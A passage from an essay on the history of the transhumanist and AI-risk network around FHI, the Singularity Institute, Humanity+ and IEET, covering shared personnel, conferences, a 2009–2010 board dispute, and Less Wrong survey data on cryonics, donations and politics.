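| Anders Sandberg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | FHI researcher from 2006 |
| Robin Hanson | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | FHI research associate from about 2006 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Singularity Institute co-founder (2000) and research fellow |
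| Ben Goertzel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Singularity Institute director of research from September 2007, there until 2010; Humanity+ board from January 2009, chair in 2010; IEET fellow |
| Michael Vassar | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Singularity Institute president, 2009–2012 |
| Michael Anissimov | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Singularity Institute advocacy director from 2004, media director from 2009 to January 2013; a founder of the Immortality Institute |
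| James Hughes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Humanity+ executive director 2004–2006, on its board until January 2010; IEET co-founder and executive director |
| David Pearce | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Humanity+ co-founder (1998) |
| Aubrey de Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Methuselah Foundation chair in 2008; Singularity Institute adviser in 2011 |
| Bruce Klein | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Immortality Institute founder (2002) and chair |
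| Patri Friedman | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Humanity+ board, 2009 |
| **Total** | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | |

The evidence varies in quality. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* gives his dates at FHI, and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates most of the Singularity Institute posts. The information about the two advisers comes from a weaker source, *Singularity Institute* (2011), a Wikipedia article that a blogger copied in April of that year. The claim that Anissimov helped found the Immortality Institute comes from a biographical note, and most accounts name only Klein as founder.

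To find how many people two organisations shared, give each person *i* a number *a* for each organisation *j*, which is 1 if they held a role there and 0 if they did not. Then multiply and add:

shared(*j*, *k*) = *a*₁ⱼ*a*₁ₖ + *a*₂ⱼ*a*₂ₖ + … + *a*₁₂ⱼ*a*₁₂ₖ

Each product is 1 only when the same person has a 1 in both columns. For the Singularity Institute and Humanity+, Bostrom and Goertzel each add 1 and everyone else adds 0, so the total is two. The results for all ten pairs follow.

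| | Singularity Institute | Humanity+ | IEET | Life extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FHI** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Singularity Institute** | | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Humanity+** | | | 3 | 0 |
| **IEET** | | | | 0 |

The entries add up to 12, and Bostrom accounts for half of them. Someone with *n* posts creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so his four posts make six links and Goertzel's three make three. Bostrom is the only person in this group who links FHI to any of the others. Seven of the twelve people have a single post.

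Two uncertain board memberships could change the figures. LittleSis, a user-edited database, lists Sandberg as a Humanity+ board member but gives no dates. Vassar ran for the same board in January 2010. If he won a seat, the Singularity Institute and Humanity+ shared three people instead of two.

A shared name is also weaker evidence than it looks. Pearce's 1 is for founding the association in 1998, before most of the other posts existed. An adviser may do nothing more than let an organisation list his name. Goertzel is a stronger link because in 2009 he was directing research at the Singularity Institute while sitting on the Humanity+ board.

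The count understates the role of people who moved between groups but held few titles. Klein has only a single 1 in the table, but he may have introduced more people to one another than anyone else listed. As chair of the Immortality Institute he travelled around the United States to interview scientists, businessmen and activists for a film, and recorded more than a hundred hours of tape. *A Conversation With Bruce J. Klein*, published on Fight Aging!, a website for supporters of life extension, described the contacts he was making as more interesting than the film. By 2008 he was using an address at Novamente, Goertzel's company, to invite "fellow Singularitarians" to the Singularity Institute's annual conference. According to the AGI Conference website, he and Goertzel also created a series of research meetings on artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle the full range of tasks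 people can.

In an essay on Lifeboat Foundation's *Michael Anissimov* page, Anissimov brought the case for reducing existential risk to immortalists, telling them to stop concentrating on funding life-extension research. He expected the treatments to arrive by default if civilisation survived, because people want to live longer and companies want to sell them the means. Bostrom had argued in 2002 that everyone tends to leave preventing extinction to others, so Anissimov concluded that people who hoped to live for centuries should put existential risk first. His reliance on the market is the weak step, because treatments that took a hundred years to arrive would not help most of the people he was addressing unless cryonics worked.

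### What a full staff list would correct

All twelve people were already well known in the network, and people become well known partly by holding several posts, so choosing them inflates the overlap. Suppose four of an organisation's 40 people also hold a post elsewhere, a true share of 10%. A historian who picks six names because they appear often will probably include those four and put the share at 67%.

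The Singularity Institute comes close to this example. Four of its six people in the table also had a role in another group. But when Karnofsky interviewed the institute in February 2011, its four full-time employees were Vassar, Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, none of whom has a documented second role in these organisations. The institute's outside links ran through its advisers, through Goertzel, who had left by then, and through Anissimov, who was presumably part-time. The institute therefore looks a good deal more closely tied to the others if one counts everyone listed on its website rather than only the people who worked there every day.

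Full lists can also show links that a list of famous people leaves out. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) lists the eight people who won seats on the Humanity+ board in January 2009: Sonia Arrison, George Dvorsky, Ben Goertzel, Todd Huffman, Mike LaTorra, Patri Friedman, Jonas Lamis and Mike Treder. Dvorsky, Goertzel, LaTorra and Treder had roles at IEET, as did Bostrom and Hughes, who were already on the board. Humanity+ and IEET thus shared at least six people that year, twice as many as in the table. A complete count would probably show that some pairs of organisations shared more people, but that shared people made up a much smaller proportion of each organisation's staff.

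Some junior people also worked with more than one group. Joel Pitt, a New Zealand scientist who stood for the Humanity+ board in 2010, had written software for OpenCog, an open-source AI project jointly funded by the Singularity Institute and Novamente. Another candidate, Kristi Scott, had been an intern at IEET since 2007, sat on a board at the Lifeboat Foundation and wrote for Humanity+'s magazine.

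### The Singularity Summits and other conferences

In 2004 and 2005 the Singularity Institute sponsored TransVision, the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference. It then started its own conference, the Singularity Summit, which it held seven times between 2006 and 2012, in the San Francisco Bay Area and New York. Anissimov helped organise the last four, according to the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

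The first Singularity Summit was held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* repeated the organisers' promise that the singularity would transform how people understood everything from business to "death itself", which was likely to interest readers who wanted to live longer. The 2008 Summit, in San Jose, had room for 500. *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* (Klein, 2008) announced Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, and Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, as its main speakers.

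Vassar moved the Summit to New York in October 2009. Forbes (2009) reported more than 800 attendees, a weekend price of $498, and talks by Kurzweil, de Grey, the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, the philosopher David Chalmers and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a donor to the institute. Sandberg of FHI spoke about whole brain emulation. In its press release, the Singularity Institute (2009) described itself as "devoted to studying the benefits and risks of advanced technologies", a description broad enough to cover almost any talk on the programme.

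Near the end, de Grey, Yudkowsky and Thiel sat on a panel with no set topic, and Vassar asked when they had first realised that they wanted to change the world. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal often critical of transhumanism, reported their answers. Thiel said he had wanted to be an entrepreneur, and after he heard about the singularity it seemed natural to help "save the world". Yudkowsky said that once he knew there was a problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world". Their answers were much alike, although de Grey researched ageing, Yudkowsky worked on AI theory and Thiel was an investor. All four men had roles at the Singularity Institute, two as staff and two as advisers, so their appearance together is better evidence of whom the institute invited than of the wider world of futurists.

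The Summits also attracted people from outside transhumanism. In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) wrote that AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. The author did not think the Singularity Institute was a good use of donations, but he respected the way people like Vassar tried to work out how to do the most good. He planned to attend that year's Summit and encouraged others to come. In 2010 there were few other places to meet people who worked on AI risk.

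Convergence08, in November 2008, involved the organisations more evenly. Foresight Institute's *Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Revolutions to be Explored at Convergence08 Unconference* lists six supporting organisations, including Humanity+, the Immortality Institute, the Methuselah Foundation and the Singularity Institute. About 300 people met for a weekend at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. It was an "unconference", where attendees set much of the programme, but it also had formal debates on synthetic biology, longevity and AI. De Grey, Goertzel and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, took part in the debates.

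Goertzel's listed affiliation varied by source. Foresight introduced him as chief executive of Novamente and chair of an AI research institute, while The Kurzweil Library's *Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Revolutions to be Explored at Convergence08* listed him as director of research at the Singularity Institute. Both descriptions were true. In *Convergence08*, an attendee's report, Peter (2008) found no one person especially impressive but thought the average remarkably high. He sampled so many sessions that he came away with a list of small ideas, including one about a company that bred very long-lived fruit flies.

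Humanity+ held H+ Summits in Irvine, California, in late 2009 and at Harvard in June 2010. Kurzweil, Wolfram and de Grey spoke at Harvard eight months after speaking at the Singularity Summit in New York. Hughes and Dvorsky also spoke at Harvard, and a writer in The New Atlantis (2010) wished that they had been given more time and Kurzweil and Wolfram less. Only de Grey appeared at all three kinds of event, which fits life extension's place in the network as a cause nearly everybody liked. Kurzweil's and Wolfram's appearances at both summits are poor evidence of a tie between the organisers, since anyone running a technology conference at the time would have been glad to have them.

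In February 2011 the institute told Karnofsky that the Summit made a small profit. The last one it ran, in San Francisco in October 2012, still covered both subjects. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, told the audience that advanced AI would probably not serve human goals unless people worked to make it do so. Mic's report, *Human Immortality*, nevertheless led with the hope of living for ever. The institute sold the Summit that December.

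### A magazine, a journal and two books

Humanity+ launched its magazine, *H+*, in autumn 2008 for a general audience. In *I'm running for the Humanity+ Board* (2009), Dvorsky wrote that 500,000 people had read the first issue, though that figure probably counts visits or downloads. The magazine carried news about enhancement, longevity and AI, and Goertzel often wrote for it.

IEET published the more scholarly *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Bostrom's paper on existential risks appeared there in 2002 and his history of transhumanism in 2005. From 2006 to 2013 he published dozens of articles and chapters, but the journal papers on his publications list from those years all appeared elsewhere, in established journals such as *Ethics*, *Minds and Machines* and *Global Policy*.

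In the same years Bostrom began to write with people from the Singularity Institute. He and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge handbook, and he and Muehlhauser wrote a short article called "Why We Need Friendly AI". With Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, he examined an argument that human-level AI must be feasible because blind evolution produced human intelligence. Evolution's success on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems about how hard the task is, because only intelligent beings can ask the question, and they would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet even if it had failed on a billion others. Co-authorship is better evidence of a working relationship than a place on an advisory board, because co-authors have to agree on a text.

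The computer scientist Amnon Eden and three colleagues edited *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012) for an academic publisher. The book included both believers in an intelligence explosion and sceptics. Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote about AI, and Goertzel co-wrote a chapter arguing that such an explosion was probable. Pearce contributed a chapter on a "biointelligence explosion", in which people would redesign their own minds and abolish suffering instead of leaving the future to machines.

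Max More and his wife, Natasha Vita-More, edited *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013). It includes work by half of the twelve people in the table (Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg, Hughes, de Grey and Goertzel), but not by Yudkowsky. Much of the book is older work. The debate on Vinge's singularity dates from 1998, and another contributor, Alexander Chislenko, had died in 2000. The choice of contributors therefore partly reflects who had been on the Extropians list in the 1990s. Goertzel, who had been a researcher at the Singularity Institute and chair of Humanity+, wrote for both books.

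### The dispute over the Humanity+ board

The World Transhumanist Association changed its public name to Humanity+ around the end of 2008, and not all its supporters liked its direction. Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009) approved of the new name but complained that the organization now presented itself as "unthreatening" and gave more attention to policy and government than to progress. The writer preferred "freedom, and getting things done directly".

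In 2012 Hughes wrote that libertarians and singularitarians had campaigned in 2009 to take over the board, and had pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman. He said Thiel's donations then helped them dominate the transhumanist movement. He added that in his surveys of members between 2003 and 2007, left-wing transhumanists had outnumbered libertarians and conservatives by two to one. Hughes was among those who left the board, and he ran the think tank on the losing side, so his account needs checking against the election results.

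In the first of the two elections, seven seats were open because five terms were ending and two directors were leaving for other projects, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2009 Humanity+ (WTA) Board Elections* (2008). Any dues-paying member could stand and vote. Friedman won a seat, but only for one year, and IEET's people did well. The notices for the two elections imply a board of ten in 2009. If so, IEET had a majority, with Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky, Treder, LaTorra and Goertzel holding six of the ten seats. Their politics differed, and Goertzel also worked for the Singularity Institute, but this is hard to describe as a defeat for Hughes's side.

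In August the board appointed a new executive director, the entrepreneur Alex Lightman. *Alex Lightman Appointed Executive Director of Humanity+* (Clement, 2009), a reply from the magazine's publisher, contains the announcement that Hughes had sent to members.

The main change to the board came at the second election, in January 2010. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2010 Humanity+ Board Elections* (2009) listed six open seats, five because terms were ending and one because a director was stepping down. On 8 January, IEET (2010) reported that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were leaving. Dvorsky had a year left in his term. Goertzel and LaTorra stayed, and Goertzel was to become chair.

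Ten people stood for the six seats, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010) reproduces their statements. None of the ten was a sitting director, so nobody lost a seat in the vote. Friedman was not among them either, so the ally Hughes named left the board when Hughes did. Directors can resign because they have already lost the argument in private, and election notices would not record that. These documents indicate a change of leadership over about a year. They contain no trace of an organised slate, and Friedman seems too minor a figure to have been at the centre of one.

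The singularitarians gained ground. Goertzel became chair, and Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, was a candidate. In his statement to voters, Vassar called the 2009 Summit "the largest H+ conference to date" and said that the institute's fellowship programme had brought graduate students into "the H+ community" full time. A few weeks earlier, Salamon had advertised the same programme on Less Wrong to people who wanted to reduce existential risk. Vassar said nothing about left and right. He hoped members would find that they disagreed less than they thought if they reasoned together openly.

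Others welcomed the change as a division of labour. A reader commenting on IEET's announcement called it a formal "divorce" and was pleased for both parties. In this reader's view, IEET could now be a practical policy institute without critics treating it as a front for transhumanists, and Humanity+ could go back to "radical and visionary futurism". Another reader thanked Hughes for having put up with "all those rightists" for so long, so at least some of IEET's supporters saw the split as political. Fight Aging!, which had grumbled in 2009, judged the new board "perhaps more energetic" in a later post, *Humanity+ Board Elections Open*, and thought the organisation was doing its job better.

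The two sides kept in touch. Hughes spoke at the H+ Summit at Harvard five months after leaving the board. According to IEET's *Day 2 Morning Liveblogging H+ Summit*, he said that the association had not run so smoothly when he was its first director. In the April 2012 election, Vita-More and Goertzel won the most votes, and IEET's *Vita-More and Goertzel re-elected to Humanity Plus Board* (2012) congratulated them both as IEET fellows. Their fellowships were two more links between Humanity+ and Hughes's institute. But Vita-More had been president of the Extropy Institute, and Goertzel had directed research at the Singularity Institute, so they came from the two camps that Hughes accused of taking over.

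## What Less Wrong readers and transhumanists believed: surveys and life extension, 2003–2016

Hughes took his two-to-one figure from surveys of the World Transhumanist Association's members. Those surveys and a later series on Less Wrong are the best evidence of what ordinary people in the network believed, as opposed to the few dozen who sat on boards and spoke at conferences.

The association surveyed its members in 2003 or 2004 (Hughes's writings differ on the year), in 2005 and in 2007. Hughes (2007) reports in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* that more than 1,100 people answered the first two. About 45% of members lived in the United States, and respondents were spread across countries in roughly the same way as members.

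Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote on Less Wrong as Yvain, posted a questionnaire on the site in 2009 and again every year from 2011 to 2014. A user called Ingres ran the next one in 2016, using mostly Alexander's questions.

| Year | Responses | Signed up for cryonics | Median chance that cryonics works | Chose unfriendly AI as likeliest great catastrophe | Chose a bioengineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
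| 2009 | 166 | 3 people (1.8%) | 10% | – | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 47 (4.3%) | 10% | 16.5% | 17.8% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 44 (3.7%) | 8% | 13.5% | 23.0% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 64 (4.3%) | 10% | 16.2% | 20.6% |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 48 (2.9%) | 10% | 17.2% | 22.5% |

None of these survey samples is random, because people chose whether to answer. In 2012 about half the respondents were lurkers, who read the site but had never written anything on it. Only about 600 respondents had ever commented, while 1,390 accounts on the site had at least ten comments each, so many of the most active users were missing. A quarter of respondents had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences, and one in twelve had never heard of them. Many people skipped questions, especially those about money.

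The 2016 figures are the hardest to compare with the rest. By then many readers had moved to other blogs and forums, and Ingres recruited from this wider "diaspora". The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) gives a median completion time of 40 minutes, and many people quit before the end. Only 1,654 of the 3,083 participants answered the question about signing up for cryonics. Among those who said what they read, 64% regularly read Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, and 13% regularly read Less Wrong.

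### Cryonics, ageing and catastrophe in 2012

The 2012 respondents were 89% male and 28 years old on average, and nearly a third worked in practical computing. Forty-four had signed up for cryonics. Another 178 said they wanted to but were procrastinating, 120 lived where it was unavailable, 472 were still thinking about it, and 275 did not want it.

A rate of 3.7% is low for a site with so much writing in favour of cryonics, but very high compared with the rate elsewhere. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* put the number of people signed up worldwide at about 2,500, and calculated that respondents to that survey were about 50,000 times as likely to be signed up as the average person on Earth. Most people in the world could never buy cryonics, so the gap between Less Wrong readers and other well-paid programmers must be much smaller.

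Most respondents did not expect cryonics to work. The median estimate of its chance of success was 8%, while the mean was 18.5%, because a minority gave high figures. A quarter of those who answered said 2% or less, and another quarter said 25% or more. The median estimate of the chance that someone now living would reach the age of 1,000 was 10%. Men averaged 24% and women 10.5%.

Alexander also asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Bioengineered pandemics came first with 23%, followed by environmental collapse with 14.5%. Unfriendly AI was third with 13.5%, just ahead of nuclear war.

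This looks like a poor result for a site whose founder meant it to prepare readers for his views on AI. After a similar result in the 2011 survey, one reader wondered whether the Singularity Institute had explained itself badly. Another replied that if most people had chosen AI, critics would have taken that as proof of groupthink. But Alexander asked which disaster was most likely before 2100, not which would be worst, so someone could think AI the greatest danger to humanity's long-term future and still expect a pandemic sooner. A disaster that killed 90% of people might also leave enough survivors to rebuild, and then it would not be existential in Bostrom's sense.

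### What readers gave

Respondents in 2012 had given an average of $309 in the past year to the Singularity Institute and its sister body, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning. They had given an average of $13 to charities working on ageing. Multiplying each average by the number of people who answered gives the totals:

Singularity Institute and CFAR: $309.30 × 961 ≈ $297,000

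Ageing charities: $13 × 953 ≈ $12,400

The first total is 24 times the second, but at least three-quarters of respondents gave nothing to either cause.

The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers were spread, shows how few donors lie behind the average. For the Singularity Institute and CFAR it was $3,921, more than twelve times the mean. If *n* people give amounts with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the squares of their gifts add up to *n*(*s*² + *m*²), which here is

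961 × (3,921² + 309.3²) ≈ 14.9 billion.

The square of a gift is the gift multiplied by itself, so it can't be more than that gift multiplied by the largest gift anyone made. Adding up over all the donors, the sum of the squares can't be more than the total multiplied by the largest gift. The largest gift was therefore at least

14.9 billion ÷ 297,000 ≈ $50,000.

So one person reported at least a sixth of all the money. The mean and standard deviation would have been about the same if six people had given $50,000 each and the other 955 had given nothing. The same calculation for ageing charities gives a largest gift of at least $2,600, about a fifth of the total.

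These figures are therefore weak evidence about what typical readers cared about. The survey was anonymous, and a single made-up gift of $50,000 would have raised the mean by about $50. The Singularity Institute also recruited donors through Less Wrong, while supporters of ageing research had their own forums and charities. The network's largest donors mattered far more to its budgets than anyone whose gifts appear in the survey.

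The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* lists gifts to particular charities. Its averages seem to cover only people who gave something, so dividing each charity's total by its average gives the number of donors.

| Charity | Total reported | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | $484,000 | 254 |
| MIRI | $142,000 | 100 |
| CFAR | $127,000 | 40 |
| SENS Research Foundation (ageing) | $9,400 | 17 |

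MIRI and CFAR together still received far more than SENS, the foundation that carried out Aubrey de Grey's anti-ageing research programme. But the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out mosquito nets, had overtaken them both. By then 39% of respondents called themselves effective altruists, a group that often recommended the charity.

### Did longer membership lead to cryonics?

Some critics took the cryonics sign-up rate as evidence that Less Wrong made people gullible. If they were right, long-standing members should have had more faith in cryonics than newcomers.

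The results differed from year to year. In 2009 people who had been in the community longer and had read more of the posts gave cryonics better odds. Alexander warned that he had tested a couple of hundred correlations, so about ten would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. In 2011 veterans were more doubtful than newcomers. He thought this might be a fluke too, but a reader found the same pattern more clearly after combining karma, time in the community and reading of the Sequences into a single score. In 2012 Alexander found no effect.

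He then compared newcomers, defined as people with less than six months on the site and no karma, with veterans, defined as people with more than two years and over 1,000 karma. The 2013 survey included 93 newcomers and 134 veterans.

| 2013 survey | Newcomers | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that cryonics works | 21% | 15% |
| Signed up | 0% | 13% |
| Did not want to sign up | 48% | 25% |

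In the 2012 data, too, veterans believed in cronics slightly less but signed up far more. Alexander thought they had learned to take ideas seriously and act on them. He compared cryonics to a badly run lottery in which a one-dollar ticket has a 10% chance of winning a million dollars. Many people would agree that the ticket was a bargain but still not buy one, because they think lotteries are for fools.

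Mitchell Porter, a reader, found a simpler explanation in the same data. Veterans who had signed up gave cryonics an average chance of 26%, compared with 12% among those who had not. The large majority had not signed up, and their doubts pulled the group's average down, so the figures did not mean that individual veterans were both unusually sceptical and unusually willing to pay. In 2016, the Brain Preservation Foundation also found that people who had signed up, or were considering it, gave higher odds than those who were not interested.

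Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer known for careful statistical essays, pooled the surveys from 2009 to 2014 in *LessWrong and cryonics*. When a survey included a question about previous participation, he excluded people who said they had answered before, which left 3,920 responses. Only 64% of these included all three answers he needed: the person's karma, their estimate of the chance that cryonics works, and how close they were to signing up.

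Karma had a correlation of 0.06 with closeness to signing up and −0.04 with belief. Squaring these correlations shows that karma accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in either one. Belief and closeness to signing up had a correlation of 0.27, so belief accounted for about 7% of the variation in closeness to signing up. Karma is a crude measure of experience, since half of the users had none and one had 15,000, and this may have hidden a stronger relationship. Gwern set out to test whether experience affected sign-up directly or only through belief, but he did not report a result.

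Even if the difference between newcomers and veterans is real, it may have little to do with training in reasoning. The newcomers had been on the site for 1.3 months on average, and signing up for cryonics takes money and paperwork. Many veterans had come from Overcoming Bias, whose two main writers both promoted cryonics, whereas more than a fifth of the 2012 respondents had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Some veterans spent time with people who had signed up, and may have done what their friends did.

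### Politics, religion and the singularity

The belief that transhumanists were mostly libertarians came partly from within the movement. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, an essay from the association's early years, Hughes complained that much of the movement's politics was the product of "elitist, male, American libertarianism". His later surveys showed that this description did not fit most of the association's members.

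Less Wrong readers came to have much the same politics. The table below counts liberals, socialists, social democrats and communists as the left, and compares them with libertarians and conservatives combined.

| Less Wrong survey | Left | Libertarian | Conservative | Left for each libertarian or conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 70 | 62 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 2011 | 671 | 352 | 30 | 1.8 |
| 2012 | 761 | 359 | 35 | 1.9 |
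| 2014 | 1,010 | 379 | 67 | 2.3 |

So in 2012 the ratio on Less Wrong was almost exactly the one Hughes had reported for transhumanists. The reputation still had some basis, since libertarians were 45% of those who stated their politics in 2009 and about 30% in 2012, when they outnumbered conservatives by ten to one. They were also more common among people who had been around longest. The reader who studied the 2011 data found that this depended on time in the community, not on karma or how much of the Sequences people had read. That suggests libertarians were concentrated among readers who had come from Overcoming Bias, and that reading Yudkowsky did not turn people into libertarians.

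The label also covered a range of views. In 2012, when Alexander let people describe their politics in their own words, slightly more wrote "left-libertarian" than "libertarian". In 2014 only 26 respondents, fewer than 2%, were registered with the US Libertarian Party. The libertarian reputation therefore fits the Extropians and the earliest Less Wrong users better than the people who came later. But surveys count everyone equally, so they can't show whether libertarians had more influence through running or funding organisations.

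Transhumanists and Less Wrong readers were both mostly secular, though the transhumanists were less so. Hughes counted 62% of the association's respondents as secular and 24% as religious or spiritual, with the rest undecided or outside his categories. On Less Wrong in 2012, 83% were atheists and about 7% believed in a god of any kind. The association had worked to attract believers, for example by sponsoring a conference on transhumanism and religion in Toronto in 2004.

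Hughes also looked for the statements that transhumanists agreed on most. In 2005, 95% of the transhumanist association's members said that people have a right to use technology to extend their mental and physical capacities, and 92% thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent. Slightly fewer, 80%, thought it would be good if people could live for hundreds of years, and 78% would consider having their minds uploaded to a computer if that were the only way to remain conscious. These are among the ten statements with the most support, so they make the members look more united than they were.

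Members were divided about the singularity. Jesse Reynolds reported on the third survey in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (2008), written for the Center for Genetics and Society, a frequent critic of transhumanism. According to Reynolds, almost a third of members expected new technology to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040", and only 46% thought humans and posthumans could live together in one society. Reynolds concluded that many members were promoting technologies they expected to do great harm. That may be unfair, because people who look forward to the singularity also expect it to be sudden and overwhelming, and some of them could have read "cataclysmic" in that sense, though this doesn't explain the coexistence figure as easily.

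Less Wrong readers seem to have expected a longer wait. Alexander asked them when the singularity would happen, if it happened at all. The median answer was 2067 in 2009, 2080 in 2011 and 2090 in 2014, and in 2014 three-quarters of those who answered gave 2060 or later. The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the answers don't support the idea that Less Wrong readers were the more excitable of the two groups.

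Some leftists, as well as libertarians, believed in a singularity. IEET later surveyed its own left-leaning supporters and found that a third were members of Humanity+. IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* reported that 58% of the radical leftists surveyed supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of the other respondents. It suggested that the idea of a sudden break leading to a new social order has long appealed to revolutionaries.

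### Why people who wanted to live longer worried about AI

Bostrom's list of transhumanist values, which Hughes reproduces, includes global security as one of three basic conditions for exploring a posthuman future. Life extension, anti-ageing research and cryonics come further down, among the values that follow from the main value. This order matches Anissimov's advice to immortalists to put existential risk first.

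AI tied the two causes more closely together. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to solve scientific problems far faster than people could. If he was right, a superintelligence with good goals might cure ageing within the lifetime of people already alive and revive people who had been frozen after death, while one with bad goals would kill the living and leave nobody to revive the frozen. Even someone who cared only about their own survival would then have a reason to support work on Friendly AI.

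Some readers reasoned this way. One person who took the 2011 survey was almost certain that cryonics was sound in principle but gave it about a 3% chance of working, because a catastrophe might come first and a good outcome might depend on Friendly AI. Others had probably ignored that risk, so the answers were hard to compare. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* records that by 2014 respondents were asked for the chance of revival assuming that no global catastrophe destroyed civilisation first.

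In the 2014 survey, people who thought it likelier that someone now alive would reach 1,000 also tended to agree more with MIRI's mission (a correlation of 0.29), as did people with more belief in cryonics (0.22). These modest correlations can't show whether hopes of a long life led people to worry about AI or whether both came from reading Yudkowsky. Agreement with the mission had a correlation of −0.17 with the answers on global catastrophe. Alexander called this weird in his write-up, apparently because he read the answers as the chance of a catastrophe. But they were estimates of the chance of getting to 2100 without one, so MIRI's supporters were more worried than other respondents, as one would expect.

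Yudkowsky and Hanson both argued publicly for cryonics. To the argument of "Timeless Identity", Yudkowsky added that life insurance made the cost affordable for young people. Hanson treated cryonics as a purchase. In 2009 he imagined someone who earns $50,000 a year and values a year of life at twice that. With future years discounted at 2%, a very long life after revival is worth $100,000 ÷ 0.02, or $5 million. He gave cryonics a 5% chance of working, and halved the value because the buyer might only half identify with the person who wakes up:

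$5 million × 0.05 × ½ = $125,000,

which was about the price of the most expensive arrangement on offer.

Several FHI researchers accepted this kind of reasoning. In June 2013 British newspapers reported that Bostrom, Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong had arranged to have themselves frozen. Bostrom and Sandberg had chosen to preserve only their heads, and Armstrong his whole body.

Hanson's calculation depends on the 5% figure, which nobody can estimate reliably. At 0.5%, cryonics would be worth $12,500 to the same buyer, far below the price. In the 2016 survey, people who worked in biology or neuroscience were less interested in cryonics than people who worked with computers. Nearly half of respondents thought that cryonics works in principle, but only 7% said it would work as companies currently practised it. Only 14 of the 106 people in that 7% had signed up.

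Other readers did not share the goal. One commenter said he had not heard a convincing argument that a vastly longer life would be a better one, and that the site's preoccupation with immortality reminded him of religion. In 2016, 14% of those who answered a question about their frustrations with Less Wrong named its interest in cryonics.

Sceptics also suspected wishful thinking, since people who hope to escape death have a motive to believe that a superintelligence will arrive in time to save them. The 2011 survey offers a rough test. The median respondent was 25, and the median date for the singularity was 2080, when that person would be 94. One reader pointed out that a 25-year-old with an ordinary life expectancy would die about nineteen years before that date. Respondents who fitted the date to their hopes would probably have chosen an earlier one, unless they expected medicine to keep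 them alive until then.

A more serious difficulty is that a personal stake in superintelligence gives people reason to want it soon as well as safe, a conflict Bostrom had left unresolved in 2002. Cryonics would ease this conflict for people who expected to be revived, because they could wait while researchers made AI safe. But the median respondent in 2012 put the chance that cryonics works at 8%, and someone who believes that risks almost as much by waiting as someone with no hope of revival.

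## Suffering reduction: from David Pearce to research on s-risks, 1995–2017

As a small child, David Pearce wanted to cure ageing, and in his early teens he decided to sign up for cryonics. But he told Maitreya One that his main concern has been "the horrendous problem of suffering". His work started a line of thought that developed alongside the network's efforts to prevent extinction and sometimes conflicted with them. Within about twenty years, it had led to research on futures that might be worse than extinction.

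### Pearce's *Hedonistic Imperative*

Pearce wrote his manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, in about six weeks in 1995. He told Sosis (2023), in *What It's Like to be a Philosopher*, that the drug selegiline had helped him shake off the melancholy of his youth. He was writing for analytic philosophers until he realised, halfway through, that anybody could read a text on the web. In the abstract on HedWeb, he promised that genetic engineering and nanotechnology "will abolish suffering in all sentient life", and called the project "hugely ambitious but technically feasible". In BLTC Research's later version, he added the word "implausible" and listed newer tools, such as genome editing.

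Pearce starts from the evolution of pain, which spread because it helped animals pass on their genes. Discontent spread for the same reason, so people who get what they want soon return to their usual mood. Wealth and comfort therefore can't end suffering, but changing the genes that set that mood might. He would begin by offering all prospective parents free genetic screening of embryos.

Pain is also useful, because it warns of damage. Pearce answers that a drop in mood could give the same warning even if the mood never fell below neutral. Someone who touched a hot stove would go from bliss to a much milder happiness, and would pull their hand away to get the bliss back. He also disputes the idea that pleasure needs pain as a contrast, pointing out that some people live with lifelong depression and no matching joys, while a few are cheerful nearly all the time. These cases show that a person's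 usual mood can be very high, but not that a body could stay safe without pain.

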